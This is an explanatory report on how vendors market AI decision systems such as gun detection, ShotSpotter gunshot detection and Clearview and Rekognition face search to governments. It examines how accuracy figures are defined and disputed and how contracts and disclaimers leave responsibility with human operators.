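# How vendors sell AI decision systems to governments as trustworthy and leave responsibility with the human operator

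## Who sells, who buys and who acts on the output

Police forces, schools, benefit offices and armed forces use software that picks out people or events for an official to deal with. Most of them buy it from private companies, because few public bodies have the staff to build such systems. The companies advertise the software as fast and reliable, but in manuals and contracts they usually add that its output is only advice and that a person makes the decision. These two claims can conflict when something goes wrong. In October 2025, for example, police in Baltimore County, Maryland, stopped four teenagers after gun-detection software raised an alert over one who had been eating Doritos, according to Matthews in *What is Omnilalert?* (2026).

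### The systems and their outputs

| Kind of system | What it outputs | Who usually acts on it |
|---|---|---|
| Gun detection | An alert, with a camera image of an object that resembles a firearm | School safety staff, then police |
| Gunshot detection | An alert that a sound was probably gunfire, with an estimated location | Police dispatchers and patrol officers |
| Face recognition | Stored faces that resemble the one in a photo or video, with similarity scores | Detectives, officers on the street |
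| Risk scores | A number for how likely a person or family is to have some later outcome | Caseworkers, judges |
| Benefit and fraud systems | A flag on a suspicious claim, or a calculated entitlement | Benefit caseworkers |
| Targeting software | Suggested people, places or objects to attack | Military analysts and commanders |

All of these outputs are estimates. The UK Government (2025) tells officials in its AI playbook to treat what a system infers about a person as a "statistically informed guess", not a fact. Most alerts appear only when a score passes a threshold that somebody has chosen. Raising the threshold reduces false positives, which are alerts for something that isn't there, but makes the system miss more of what it is looking for. Whoever sets the threshold therefore makes part of the decision before an official sees anything.

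### The parties

The vendor is the company that makes or sells the system. An integrator is a separate firm that installs it and connects it to the buyer's existing cameras or databases. The agency is the public body that buys it, and the operator is the person who receives the output and acts on it, such as an officer, a caseworker or a school principal. European law uses "provider" and "deployer" for roughly the vendor and the agency. Security Business' *Legal Brief* (2026) describes a sale in Nashville, Tennessee, that involved all four. The vendor was Omnilert, a Virginia company whose software searches camera footage for guns. System Integrations, a Tennessee firm, installed the product, and the city's school district was the agency.

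Often there are more parties than that. A deployment in a Delaware school district in August 2026 involved the gun-detection vendor ZeroEyes, a second company, Advantech, and the Camden Police Department, according to a release in Police Magazine, *ZeroEyes, Advantech & Camden Police Partner to Bring AI Gun Detection Technology* (2026). A vendor can also be another vendor's customer. Goodwin and Salem point out in *Can Government of and by API Still Be Government ‘for the People’?* (2026) that Palantir has built Anthropic's Claude model into platforms that the US government was using in connection with operations involving Iran. An error in a product like that could start at a company that has no contract with the agency.

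Vendors commonly describe their products as decision support, meaning that the system advises and a person decides. Santoro's *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?* (2026) fairly describes the older products of this type, which flagged risks, summarised case files or ranked options while an official visibly made the choice. Santoro doubts that the label still fits systems that keep adjusting themselves across many decisions at once. But the label is useful to vendors because in some places it is close to a condition of sale. The UK Government's playbook, for example, allows services that affect a person's legal status or rights to use AI only to support a human's decision.

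### From pitch to action

Most of what follows about the early steps comes from *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (Johnson, Silva and colleagues, 2024), which is based on interviews with 19 employees of seven US cities. The sample is small, leans towards large cities and includes no vendors.

In a full competitive purchase, the city publishes a request for proposals, vendors reply in writing, and a city panel scores the replies. One procurement specialist showed Johnson and colleagues a past purchase in which ten employees scored each vendor from 1 to 15 on several criteria before the panel picked three finalists for a live demonstration. The vendor runs the demonstration, and the researchers found that sales representatives did much to shape what officials believed AI could do. Vendors often left out basic facts about a system unless someone asked, and in one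 purchase of a chatbot, nobody raised the possibility of wrong answers.

Vendors may advertise much more than software. When Baltimore County's schools bought Omnilert's system, Omnilert (2023) advertised a single product that combined gun detection, "human verification", the activation of safety systems and the warning of people in danger. A buyer could reasonably conclude that the human check was part of the product. A later Omnilert release about Sarasota County, Florida, included praise for a school safety programme that "removes the potential for human error".

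Some sales start with a pilot, which can be a trial that the buyer is free to end or something closer to the first stage of installation. Hempfield Area High School in Pennsylvania agreed to help train CurvePoint's weapons detector and switched it off after it kept mistaking everyday items for guns, according to TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026). Baltimore County's pilot looks more like a first stage of installation. The school system asked its board for $2.66 million in spending authority and planned to "pilot" the software in high schools, then middle schools, with every school covered by the end of February 2024, according to *Gun detection technology proposed to enhance BCPS school safety* (2023).

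The next step is the contract. Conduit Street's *Safer Schools* (2023) records that Baltimore County's board approved one in August 2023 that runs to May 2027. The proposal had listed software, monitoring, equipment, round-the-clock support and training. Control at this step depends on who wrote the draft. Cities and vendors both keep standard templates, and they bargain over terms such as whether the vendor will pay if someone sues the city for bias. Details that looked minor can matter later. One city that was struggling to reach its vendor discovered that the contract allowed it five support calls.

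Governments acquire many AI systems without negotiating with the vendor. Johnson and colleagues concluded that cities most often acquire AI without a formal competition. If the price is below a set limit, an employee may pay with a government card, and the city then accepts the vendor's terms of use unchanged. A city can also "piggyback" on a contract that another government negotiated, often without renegotiating it. Vendors sometimes donate the software, as Palantir did with its predictive policing technology in New Orleans.

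Installation divides control further, and the parties may later disagree about who had it. In January 2025 a student opened fire at Antioch High School in Nashville, and the system gave no warning before the shooting. The software ran on about a quarter of the school's cameras, and Omnilert told WPLN News that the district had chosen which ones. A student wounded in the attack has sued both companies, alleging among other things that the integrator configured or positioned the cameras negligently. The performance a buyer gets from a detector depends partly on choices the vendor may not make, including where a camera points and how well lit the room is.

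Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff & Community Update* (2025) says alerts go to the district's own safety staff, who validate or cancel them and call the police if they find a real threat. Principals receive the same notifications, but only for awareness. Matthews includes an earlier step that the district left out, in which Omnilert's monitoring staff review alerts above a set threshold before passing them on. According to text in an Iowa state contract file, another vendor, IntelliSee, offers to have its own team verify alerts and escalate them to 911, so a vendor's employee can be the one who brings in the police.

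The vendor usually has no control over the last step, the action itself. The officer who arrives may not have seen the image or its score, and may have only a dispatcher's report of someone with a weapon. This makes "the operator" harder to identify than the definition suggests. In a chain like Baltimore County's, a safety manager acts on the software's output, while the officer acts on other people's interpretation of it.

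### In the loop, on the loop and fully automatic

A human in the loop must review or approve an output before it takes effect. A human on the loop monitors the system and can intervene, but the system goes ahead unless that person stops it. Under full automation, which some writers call "out of the loop" or "off the loop", outputs take effect with nobody reviewing them or standing by to intervene.

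These terms are common in debates about weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) sorted robotic weapons into those that fire only on a human command, those that fire under the supervision of someone who can override them, and those that need no human input. Its definition of a "fully autonomous weapon" also included some machines with a human on the loop, if the supervision was too limited to make a real difference. The Pentagon instead used the term "autonomous weapon system", which covered human-supervised weapons as well as unsupervised ones, as Human Rights Watch's *Review of US Policy on Killer Robots* (2013) notes. *Principles into Practice*, a text on AI in the military, adds a person "over the loop", who has strategic oversight but may have less information or less ability to step in.

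Civilian regulators have borrowed the idea of a human in the loop without settling what it means. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) draw on an article by Ben Green to report that more than forty US government policies require human oversight or involvement in algorithmic decisions. They would class some of Green's examples as "on" the loop, not "in" it. They define the human in the loop as an individual involved in one particular algorithmic decision because most regulators think of it that way, but they call this definition misleading, since people affect these systems at many other points.

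A hypothetical example shows how loosely the labels fit. A county benefit office buys a program that gives every housing-benefit claim a fraud score from 0 to 100. Each night the program pays the claims that score below 80 and suspends payment on the rest. A supervisor can see the suspensions on a screen and lift any of them. A caseworker has to open the file and press "approve" to end a claim permanently.

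The vendor calls this a human in the loop because nobody loses a benefit permanently without a caseworker's decision. The office manager calls it a human on the loop because payments stop automatically and the supervisor can restore them. If a claimant's payment stops on a Friday night along with 299 others, and the supervisor gets through only 40 on Monday, hers may still be suspended when her rent is due on Tuesday. For her, the system was fully automatic. All three are honestly describing the same software, but they count different events as the decision: the end of the claim for the vendor, the suspension for the manager, and the unpaid rent for the claimant.

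The UK Government's playbook tries to address this by requiring "meaningful" human input. It asks departments to design and document the stages at which a person reviews an output, and what further information that person will consider. According to the playbook, how much involvement is enough depends on factors such as the output's complexity, its potential impact and the specialist knowledge needed. Departments must therefore at least identify when someone reviews an output, but the playbook does not specify how much time that person should spend on each file.

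### Why an agency often cannot test before it buys

Agencies often can't check a vendor's claims in advance to learn how much their operators should rely on an alert. The cities that Johnson and colleagues studied had to negotiate and sign contracts before they could use the vendors' paywalled systems, and several city employees regretted the terms only after harm had surfaced.

Governments that ask vendors for evidence do not always get it. Vendors often cited intellectual property when they refused requests, even requests to answer standard questionnaires about their products. Cities could not get access to models or training data, and when some asked for accuracy figures by demographic group, vendors refused those too. One city's IT director walked away when a vendor called basic performance information "proprietary", because city policy made that answer unacceptable and gave her the authority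 to refuse. Reviewers elsewhere lacked that authority, and purchases went ahead even though the vendors had not met the buying city's standards. One vendor, however, disclosed the limits of its autonomous drones, and the city used that information to keep them out of settings where they were inaccurate.

Even full disclosure is useful only if someone can interpret it. Five of the seven cities had no capacity to develop AI themselves. Their usual software reviews covered security, ease of use and compatibility with existing systems, on the assumption that the program did what its makers intended. One privacy specialist's department did ask vendors for a statistical measure of fit, but the specialist wondered how anyone there would know whether the answer was good. Vendors also measured performance on their own private datasets because there were no shared benchmarks, so a city could not easily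 compare products.

The hardest obstacle to measuring how often a system is wrong is that the agency may have no record of the right answers. IntelliSee concedes in its sales text that most organisations, including public schools, "will never suffer a shooting event". A school can count its false alarms, but it will probably never have enough real guns on camera to learn how many the software would miss. Similarly, if investigators open only the claims that fraud software flags, nobody finds out how many fraudulent claims it missed. An office that ends a flagged claim without a proper inquiry may also never learn that the flag was wrong.

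Governments don't automatically learn how well a system works by using it. One city wanted to know whether its gunshot-detection system was still working well. The vendor supplied no evaluations and no advice on how to do one, so staff had to invent their own measures. Some of the employees Johnson and colleagues interviewed liked doing this work because a vendor has little reason to publish unfavourable results. Others thought monitoring was the vendor's job.

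Operators inherit these arrangements, usually without having taken part in the purchase. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop (2025)* warns that such arrangements can fail in ways the human can't control, and that the law may then make that person a scapegoat. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone". Omnilert describes its system as best used alongside other technologies and trained staff, which implies that those staff have real work to do. When a vendor promises reliability but assigns the decision to a person, it is unclear who answers for an error.

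## How vendors measure and advertise accuracy

A vendor that calls its system "99.9% accurate" may mean several things. For a gun detector, the figure could be the share of real guns that the software flags, the share of harmless objects that it leaves alone, or the share of its alerts that are correct. An operator who receives an alert needs to know the third figure, which can be far lower than the other two.

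### Sensitivity, specificity and precision

Sensitivity is the share of real cases that a system flags. If ten people carry guns past a camera and the software raises an alert for nine of them, its sensitivity is 90%. Specificity is the share of harmless cases that it does not flag. Precision is the share of its alerts that are correct, and it depends on the base rate (how common guns are among everything the camera sees) as well as on the quality of the software:

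precision = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [(sensitivity × base rate) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

The part before the division sign is the rate of correct alerts. The part after it adds the rate of false ones.

Suppose a school's cameras produce 1,000,000 observations and ten of them contain a gun. The software has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 99.9%, figures that would look excellent in an advertisement. On average it flags 9.5 of the ten guns. It also flags 0.1% of the 999,990 harmless observations, which is about 1,000 false alerts. Precision, the share of alerts that are correct, is therefore 9.5 divided by about 1,009.5, or just under 1%, so a guard who concludes from experience that the alerts are nearly always wrong is correct.

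The vendor could still advertise this product as 99.9% accurate, because it classified 99.9% of all observations correctly. But a system that never raised an alert would score 99.999% on the same measure, so overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well a product detects rare events.

A much larger share of the same software's alerts would be correct where guns are more common. With 10,000 guns in the million observations, it would raise about 9,500 correct alerts and 990 false ones, a precision of about 91%. With only ten guns, it would need a specificity of about 99.999% for half of its alerts to be correct. So a precision figure from one site doesn't apply to a site with a different base rate, and a vendor that quotes sensitivity and specificity without a base rate has not told the buyer how many false alerts to expect.

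### ShotSpotter's guarantee

The best-documented dispute over a vendor's accuracy figures concerns ShotSpotter, a gunshot-detection system made by SoundThinking, formerly also called ShotSpotter. Microphones around a neighbourhood pick up loud bangs, and software estimates where each one came from and discards those that clearly aren't gunshots. An employee at the company's review centre then listens to the recording, looks at the sound wave and decides whether to alert the police, usually in under a minute.

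The company's early guarantee was 80%. An older contract with the City of South Bend shows that this was a guarantee of sensitivity, meaning the share of outdoor gunfire that the system would detect and locate to within 25 metres of the shooter.

The number became controversial because of a 2017 attempted murder trial in San Francisco, in which the system had first put the shooting about a block from where it happened. According to the San Francisco Examiner's *Courtroom testimony reveals accuracy of SF gunshot sensors a ‘marketing’ ploy* (2017), Paul Greene, a forensic analyst at the company, testified as an expert witness that the sales and marketing department, not the engineers, had put the guarantee together. "We need to give them [customers] a number," Greene said. Ralph Clark, the chief executive, answered that the 80% was a kind of subscription warranty and that customers usually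 got much better performance.

When Vice News returned to this testimony in 2021, ShotSpotter (2021) accused it of twisting Greene's words to suggest that the company's accuracy rates came from marketing, and said that its newer figure of 97% came directly from police departments' reports. The objection is partly right. Greene was talking about the 80% guarantee, two years before the period that the 97% describes, so his testimony isn't evidence that marketing made up the later number. A company may also reasonably guarantee less than it expects to deliver. But ShotSpotter did not deny what Greene had said about the guarantee, so buyers should read the 80% as a commercial term and not as a test result.

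By 2021 the guarantee had risen to 90%. The contract that went before the council of the City of Springfield, Missouri (2021) and the City of Sacramento's *Agreement* (2025) define the performance rate in nearly the same words. It is the number of gunfire incidents the system located accurately, as a percentage of all the incidents it located accurately, put in the wrong place or missed. The rate covers only shots fired fully outdoors, without a silencer, from guns above .25 calibre. It also excludes New Year's Eve and Independence Day, with 48 hours on either side, when fireworks are most common.

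The formula has no term for false alerts. It also requires more proof of failures than of successes. A missed or misplaced shooting counts against the company only if the customer has physical or other credible evidence that gunfire took place, and the customer has to report the misses. The definition of an accurately located incident doesn't require such evidence. Under both contracts, the company also sends police a "probable gunfire" alert when its reviewer is uncertain. This may be sensible, since someone could die if a shooting is missed, but it makes some false alerts inevitable.

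New York's police department added a similar standard when it renewed its contract in 2021. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department’s Oversight*, published in June 2024, gives the formula as alerts sent to police divided by the sum of those alerts and the shootings that the sensors missed or the company wrongly dismissed. In Manhattan in January 2022, the company sent 102 alerts, missed 18 shootings and wrongly dismissed two, so its score was 102 divided by 122, or 84%. If it had sent another 100 alerts that month, all for firecrackers, its score would have risen to 91% and met the standard. There is no sign that the company did this, and police would soon object to so many false alerts. But the formula gives the company's reviewers a reason to send doubtful alerts, because even false ones raise the score.

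The financial penalties are modest. Sacramento's contract sets three standards: the 90% detection rate, a 60-second limit for reviewing at least 90% of incidents, and 99.9% availability. The city gets one free week of service, worth about $10,200 at the annual price of $530,889, for each quarter in which the company misses at least two of them. The company pays no penalty for a quarter in which it misses only the detection target. New York's terms are stricter. If the company falls below 90% in a borough in at least two months of a quarter, it owes two weeks of that borough's fees. Manhattan fell short in 30 of the 41 months to December 2022, though all five boroughs were above 90% in the first half of 2023.

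SoundThinking's *Response to Campaign Zero Claims* (2024) says it is "absolutely false" that the company is not contractually liable for false alerts. The service standards in these three cities don't support that response, because none of them sets a penalty for false alerts.

### Where the 97% comes from

The advertised 97% is a different measure. In 2021 the company hired Edgeworth Analytics to check it. *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy* (2022) took the 672,496 alerts that the company sent to all its customers from 2019 to 2021 and counted four kinds of error: false alerts, shootings that the company detected but dismissed, shootings that it missed, and shootings that it placed more than 25 metres from the right location. The resulting accuracy was 97.69%, with false alerts making up 0.36%. The next year's check, Edgeworth Economics' *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter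 Accuracy, 2019-2022* (2023), put accuracy for 2022 at 97.63%.

This measure includes false alerts, which the contracts leave out. But the company learns of possible errors only when customers report them, and its own staff then decide whether they were errors. If officers find nothing and nobody tells the company, the alert counts as correct. *Research Findings*, from the MacArthur Justice Center, a legal advocacy group that campaigns against the system, calls the 97% a tally of customer complaints. That is harsh but close to Edgeworth's own description of the data.

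Edgeworth tested whether customers' under-reporting of errors inflated the accuracy rate. It removed the customers that reported possible errors least often, first the bottom 5% and then the bottom 10%. It also recalculated the rate as if those customers had reported possible errors as often as the customer at the cut-off and had been right every time. Accuracy fell by less than one percentage point in each case, so the average doesn't depend much on the few customers that report least. The test can't show the effect of under-reporting by nearly all customers, because it compares customers only with one another and not with what happened on the street.

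Under-reporting is probably widespread. A rate of 0.36% means that customers nationwide reported roughly 2,400 false alerts over three years. In Chicago alone, police answered about 45,600 alerts in 17 months without documenting any evidence of a gun crime. Many of those alerts may have been real shots, but the police can have reported very few of them as errors.

Two honest accuracy figures for the same system can be far apart, as an invented example shows. A city receives 1,000 gunshot alerts in a month. Officers find shell casings, a victim or a witness at 130 of the locations and nothing at the other 870. They report five of the 870 to the vendor as false alerts because they found teenagers setting off fireworks there. They also report 26 shootings that the system missed. The vendor therefore knows of 31 errors among 1,026 events and advertises 97% accuracy. The city's auditor divides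 130 by 1,000 and publishes 13%. If half of the 870 alerts were gunfire, the true precision would be 56.5%, but readers could not work that out from either published figure.

The company's "false positive rate" of 0.5% appears to mean the share of its alerts that customers reported as false. Statisticians normally use that term for the share of harmless events that trigger an alert, which here would be the share of all backfires, firecrackers and hammer blows that the company mistook for gunfire. Nobody has measured what share of the alerts are real gunfire, but a reader who takes the 0.5% at face value will conclude that it is 99.5%.

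*The need for rigorous software verification and validation of ShotSpotter* (Matthews, Murray and Dean, 2022) argues that customer complaints cannot replace testing. It calls for the independent checking that engineers apply to medical devices and aircraft, done by people whose budget and management are separate from the developer's. For a gunshot detector, that would mean exposing the system to known gunfire and other known sounds under realistic conditions, then publishing how often it misses gunfire and how often it mistakes other sounds for gunfire. The MacArthur Justice Center maintains that SoundThinking, the company that sells ShotSpotter, has never published such a study. SoundThinking rejects the charge that it has never published validation test results.

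### What police found when they arrived

Several auditors and researchers have instead compared alerts with police records.

| Who counted | Place and period | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacArthur Justice Center | Chicago, July 2019 to April 2021 | More than 40,000 dispatches that found no gun crime | 89% of dispatches found no evidence of gun-related crime |
| MacArthur Justice Center | Chicago, April 2021 to April 2022 | 31,640 dispatches that found no gun crime | 90.4% found no such evidence |
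| Chicago Office of Inspector General | Chicago, January 2020 to May 2021 | 50,176 alerts | 4,556 (9.1%) produced evidence of a gun-related offence |
| New York City Comptroller | New York, June 2023 | 940 alerts | 122 confirmed (13%), 771 unconfirmed (82%), 47 unfounded (5%) |

The first and third rows draw on city records from overlapping periods, so they are not independent. In the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *The Chicago Police Department’s Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021), only 41,830 of the alerts had a recorded outcome, and the share with evidence rises to 10.9% when the others are excluded. New York's June figure was fairly typical of the eight months the comptroller sampled, in which between 8% and 20% of alerts were confirmed as shootings.

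These percentages don't measure precision either, because when officers find nothing, there may still have been a shot that left no evidence. SoundThinking (2024) gave reasons this can happen in its reply to the New York audit. Revolvers don't eject casings, a person firing from a car may drive off with them, and shooters may pick them up because police can trace them. Most shots hit nobody, wounded people sometimes leave, and witnesses often refuse to talk. Many alerts also come at night, when officers can't access private cameras. The company attached recordings from several New York incidents that police never confirmed and said an untrained listener could tell they were gunfire.

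The argument is sound but limited. New York's police add that they record only what officers find on the first visit, so a shell casing found the next morning doesn't change the count. But the auditors listed 771 alerts as unconfirmed and only 47 as unfounded, so they did not treat every unconfirmed alert as false, as the company implies in its letter that they did. They did describe the officers' hours spent on both groups as potential waste.

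Based on those numbers, between 13% and 95% of the alerts in June 2023 were correct, depending on how many of the unconfirmed alerts were gunfire. That range is too wide to settle whether the system works. But even at 95%, 5% of alerts were false, about ten times the rate the company advertised. San Diego's police department reported that 12.3% of alerts were unfounded, though it included alerts where officers simply found no evidence.

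A city could narrow the range by drawing a random sample of the unconfirmed alerts and having listeners with no stake in the result judge the audio, which the company keeps. That would be far better evidence than examples the vendor picked, though even good listeners would have trouble with some fireworks.

SoundThinking's *Why the Chicago OIG Report is Misunderstood* also objects that Chicago's inspector general audited how police used the tool, not how well it worked, and used data that the inspector general's report described as incomplete. The objection is fair, and the inspector general blamed the police for part of the problem. The Associated Press quoted the finding that the department's "record-keeping practices" were obstructing any meaningful analysis. SoundThinking also pays for rebuttals. One of them, Edgeworth Economics' *Independent Analysis of the MacArthur Justice Center Study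 on ShotSpotter in Chicago*, objects that the study omitted the reason for the sensors' locations, which was that those districts had the most homicides and gun crime. That matters to a debate about discrimination, but it doesn't change how many alerts led to evidence.

Vendors and critics can interpret the same number in opposite ways. Sacramento's staff told their council in 2025 that 607 of the city's 4,136 gunshot alerts from 2020 to 2024 came with a call from the public. They presented the other 3,529 as gunfire that police would otherwise not have heard about. A sceptic would say that some of those alerts may have been false, since nobody called to report a shot. The staff report omits how often officers found evidence of gunfire, so readers can't tell which interpretation is right.

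The company usually supports the first reading with a figure from the Brookings Institution, a research organisation, which found that about 88% of gunfire incidents go unreported. But Brookings calculated this by comparing emergency calls with ShotSpotter's own detections. If some of those detections were firecrackers, some of the unreported gunfire never happened, so the figure can't show that the detections are accurate. As a partial check, only 33 of New York's 122 confirmed shootings in June 2023, or 27%, had no matching emergency call. The share for all gunfire is probably higher, because emergency calls help police confirm shootings.

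### From accuracy to usefulness

SoundThinking's broader response to the New York audit was that the audit "measures the wrong thing". The company considers it more important to measure whether police learn of gunfire quickly enough to save lives. A system with low precision could still do well on that measure, and a city may decide that many wasted trips are justified if an ambulance reaches one bleeding person in time.

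The evidence on ShotSpotter's benefits is mixed. New York's auditors found that officers reached ShotSpotter alerts 1 minute 38 seconds sooner than emergency calls about outdoor shots, while the publicly claimed advantage was five minutes. Police replied that the true gap is larger because people hesitate before they call. The Chicago Justice Project's *What does the science say about ShotSpotter?* (2024) describes a Northeastern University study that found better response times and evidence recovery, but not the arrests and the fall in gun violence promised in the sales pitch.

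A 2026 study of Detroit by Kinsman and colleagues was less favourable. It found no meaningful effect on response times or on arrests for shootings, according to *ShotSpotter Fails on Its Own Claims* (Blake, 2026), a University of Michigan brief that urges the city not to renew its contract. Of nearly 6,000 alerts since the system's arrival, two led to an arrest. An arrest is a much harder test than finding a shell casing, so this figure is not comparable with the 9% and 13% above.

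SoundThinking has been inconsistent about whether arrests are a fair test of its product. The Illinois Criminal Justice Information Authority's *Police Technology* records the company's position that the system exists to tell police about gunfire, not to increase arrests. But in a June 2024 letter to four members of Congress, the company listed a greater likelihood of arresting assailants among its reasons for creating the product (SoundThinking, 2024). A buyer who wants to hold a vendor to such a benefit has to write it into the contract, and the 90% guarantee does not mention arrests, response times or lives saved.

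### The campaign in Portland

In *Lobbying and lawsuits*, Levinson (2022) used city emails to reconstruct how the company sold ShotSpotter in Portland, Oregon. A volunteer group that the city had set up to oversee the police bureau's gun violence team did much of this work. Its two leaders said that police officers first suggested they look into ShotSpotter. In April 2022 they travelled with officers to Tampa, Florida, to watch the system in use. The company gave the group presentations and answered its questions, and in July the group recommended that the city buy the system.

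After the trip, a police captain put the group's leaders in touch with Terri Greene, the company's western region director. The captain said that police emails were subject to public records law and encouraged the volunteers to share their contact details and communicate directly. A police spokesperson later called the reminder about public records an ordinary courtesy, but Levinson found no similar one in 70 pages of emails.

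When local news coverage turned critical in August, Terri Greene sent the mayor's director of community safety seven pages of talking points. One point cited a New York University study that found that assaults fell 30% in parts of St. Louis County with ShotSpotter. The same study found no change in arrests. City council staff pressed the company about its poor results elsewhere, and one of them told Levinson that the company never answered some of their questions.

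The company also tried to overcome objections to its price. The group's chair said that Terri Greene had pointed them to one or two possible sources of federal money. The company spent $160,000 on lobbying in 2021, partly to let cities use federal grants for gunfire detection. In Springfield, it offered to waive the fee for one of three square miles if the city signed a three-year contract before the end of March 2021.

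Portland asked volunteers to judge the accuracy claims, and they got much of their information from the vendor and from police officers who were already interested. The police chief, at first unconvinced, told Levinson that listening to the group had helped to change his mind. The mayor decided to go ahead with a pilot, but by June 2024 the company had acknowledged that Portland had not acted on the recommendation.

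### Other ways to claim that a system works

The company nevertheless told Congress that the Portland group's recommendation was further confirmation of the system's benefits. In the same letter, it asked readers to give "great weight" to the more than 170 cities and towns that used ShotSpotter. Vendors often cite customer numbers in place of test results. These numbers are some evidence, since a product that failed completely would struggle to win renewals. But if each city buys partly because the others did, the 170th contract adds very little evidence to the first few. Cities also renew for reasons other than accuracy. Sacramento's staff recommended staying with the company partly because switching to a rival's product would require an adjustment period of about three months and take up police time.

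Face-recognition vendors often quote laboratory scores. Clearview AI, which sells face searches to police, has advertised that in a US government test its software found the right person among 12 million mugshots 99.85% of the time. Mugshots are well-lit pictures of people facing a camera, while a detective may have a blurred frame from a shop's ceiling camera. William Crumpler of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, reported in 2020 that one leading algorithm's error rate rose from 0.1% on high-quality mugshots to 9.3% on pictures taken in uncontrolled settings. Laboratory tests also usually measure how often the software finds someone who is in the database, but the person a detective is looking for may not be in it. Mistaken matches have led police to arrest innocent people.

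The apparent accuracy of crime-prediction software depends heavily on the comparison a vendor chooses. PredPol, later renamed Geolitica, sold police forces daily maps of small areas where it expected crime. In a Los Angeles trial, researchers including the company's founders found that its method predicted 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as human analysts did. In 2023, the news organisation The Markup measured how often a crime of the predicted type was reported to the police at the predicted place and time. Of 23,631 predictions made for Plainfield, New Jersey, in 2018, fewer than 100 matched a reported crime, a success rate below half a percent. Both results can be true, because software can predict more crime than analysts do and still be wrong almost every time. Patrols could have prevented some of the predicted crimes, but a Plainfield police captain told The Markup that the department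 had hardly used the software.

Words such as "responsible" and "trustworthy" are harder to check than any of these numbers. When Palantir introduced its AI platform for armed forces in 2023, it advertised controls to keep the use of language models legal and ethical. Controls over who may see data or approve an action are useful, but they don't measure how often the software suggests the wrong target.

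*The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar, Horowitz and Selbst, 2022) argues that people who debate AI policy, critics included, tend to assume that a system does what its maker says and ask only whether its use is fair or ethical. The failures it documents include systems built for tasks that no software could do, engineering mistakes, products that broke down in use, and false or exaggerated descriptions of what a product could do. On this view, the seller should have to show that a system works before anyone asks whether it is trustworthy.

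That demand is harder to apply than it sounds, because a seller can choose what "works" means. SoundThinking can cite a 97% accuracy rate and shooting victims whom officers reached in time, even though New York's comptroller found that officers responded to alerts 818 times in one month without confirming a shooting. A city can hold a vendor only to a definition it set beforehand, and New York's did not count false alerts.

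## How product documents and contracts leave the decision to the operator

In August 2026 the city of North Port, Florida, announced that it planned to renew its police department's subscription to Clearview AI's face search without inviting other bids. The City of North Port's *Notice of Intent to Award a Sole/Single Source Procurement* (2026) includes an affidavit about what makes the product unique, in which Clearview's chief legal officer states that its algorithm has achieved "greater than 99% accuracy across all demographics" in US government tests. But in the attached terms of service, Clearview "makes no guarantees as to the accuracy" of its software or of the data a search returns.

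The two statements can both be true. A footnote limits the 99% figure to images such as mugshots, visa pictures and border photos, and Clearview warns in its terms that results can be worse if the submitted photo is poor or the person has few pictures online. But the 99% figure helps the city justify the purchase, and the disclaimer limits what the city can claim if a search goes wrong.

### What Clearview's customers agree to

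US sales law adds basic promises of quality to many sales, and a seller's factual statements can become promises too. Sellers use warranty disclaimers to cancel as many of these promises as the law allows. Clearview's disclaimer leaves North Port with no accuracy figure to enforce. ShotSpotter's customers at least have a 90% guarantee, although it does not count false alerts.

Clearview also makes the customer responsible for "independently verifying" its search results, which it calls "indicative", before relying on them in any legal process. This is good advice, and it lets Clearview say after a wrongful arrest that the police didn't do what they had agreed to do. But Clearview doesn't explain in the clause what counts as verification, so a detective could take it to mean comparing two photos, or finding evidence unrelated to the person's face.

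Clearview trains users to operate the product, but the city must provide any further training and rules needed for lawful use. The order form names a police commander as the administrator who must oversee the department's users, and Clearview accepts "no responsibility or liability" if those users break the terms. Clearview may audit an account or cut off access, but it has no duty to do either, and it may answer a complaint with "any (or no) action".

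In a brochure, Clearview AI told police that "rapid identifications lead to early apprehensions", and in an older version of its *Code of Conduct* it claimed to take "every step necessary" to ensure correct and lawful use. Yet in a list of answers for police customers, it told officers that they "MUST conduct further research" to verify an identity, and that it had not designed the system to produce evidence for court. The product supplies a set of similar faces to investigate, but an officer who read only the brochure would expect an identification.

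### The Rekognition dispute

Amazon's face-matching software, Rekognition, gives each pair of faces a similarity score and returns the pairs that score above a threshold. The customer chooses the threshold, but Amazon sets a default for customers who don't.

In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil-rights organisation, tested the product at its default setting. The ACLU built a database of 25,000 publicly available arrest photos and searched it using pictures of every current member of Congress (Snow, 2018, *Amazon’s Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots*). The software wrongly matched 28 of the 535 members, about 5%, with people who had been arrested. The test cost $12.33. People of colour made up nearly 40% of the false matches but only 20% of Congress, though in a sample of 28 that gap is five or six people.

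The default threshold was 80%. According to The Washington Times (2018), Amazon's cloud division replied that this was acceptable for "photos of hot dogs, chairs" and the like. *About-Face*, a timeline by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), records that an Amazon spokesperson first said the company advised police to use at least 95%. The same day, Amazon published a blog post that recommended 99%. *Amazon recommends 99% or higher confidence match when using facial recognition* (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, 2018) quotes Amazon's concession in the post that 80% was "not the right setting for public safety use cases". Amazon also ran its own version of the test, with more than 850,000 faces and a 99% threshold, and reported no false matches.

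Amazon's reply is a good defence of the algorithm, because a test at an 80% threshold can't show how the software performs at 99%, but it is a weaker defence of the product. The ACLU used the default settings that a police force would get, and Amazon had published a post with a police client in which the example threshold was 85%. Amazon's own test also left out the additional matches that the software misses at a high threshold.

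Some police forces accept lower confidence in exchange for more leads. In early 2019 Gizmodo revealed that the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, was using Amazon's Rekognition with no minimum score, so the system returned the five closest faces however low they scored. Amazon had worked with the office on how to use the system. The head of AI at Amazon's cloud division defended the practice because "every lead is reviewed and investigation is 100% human driven", and a spokesman spoke favourably of the police's willingness to make this trade-off. Amazon later published guidelines that again told police always to use a 99% threshold for identification.

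In 2018 Amazon had advised police to combine a high threshold with human review. In the Oregon case it used human review to excuse the lack of any threshold. A detective on a cold case may reasonably prefer five weak leads to none, but without a threshold the reviewer gets more wrong matches, and the review is the only protection against them.

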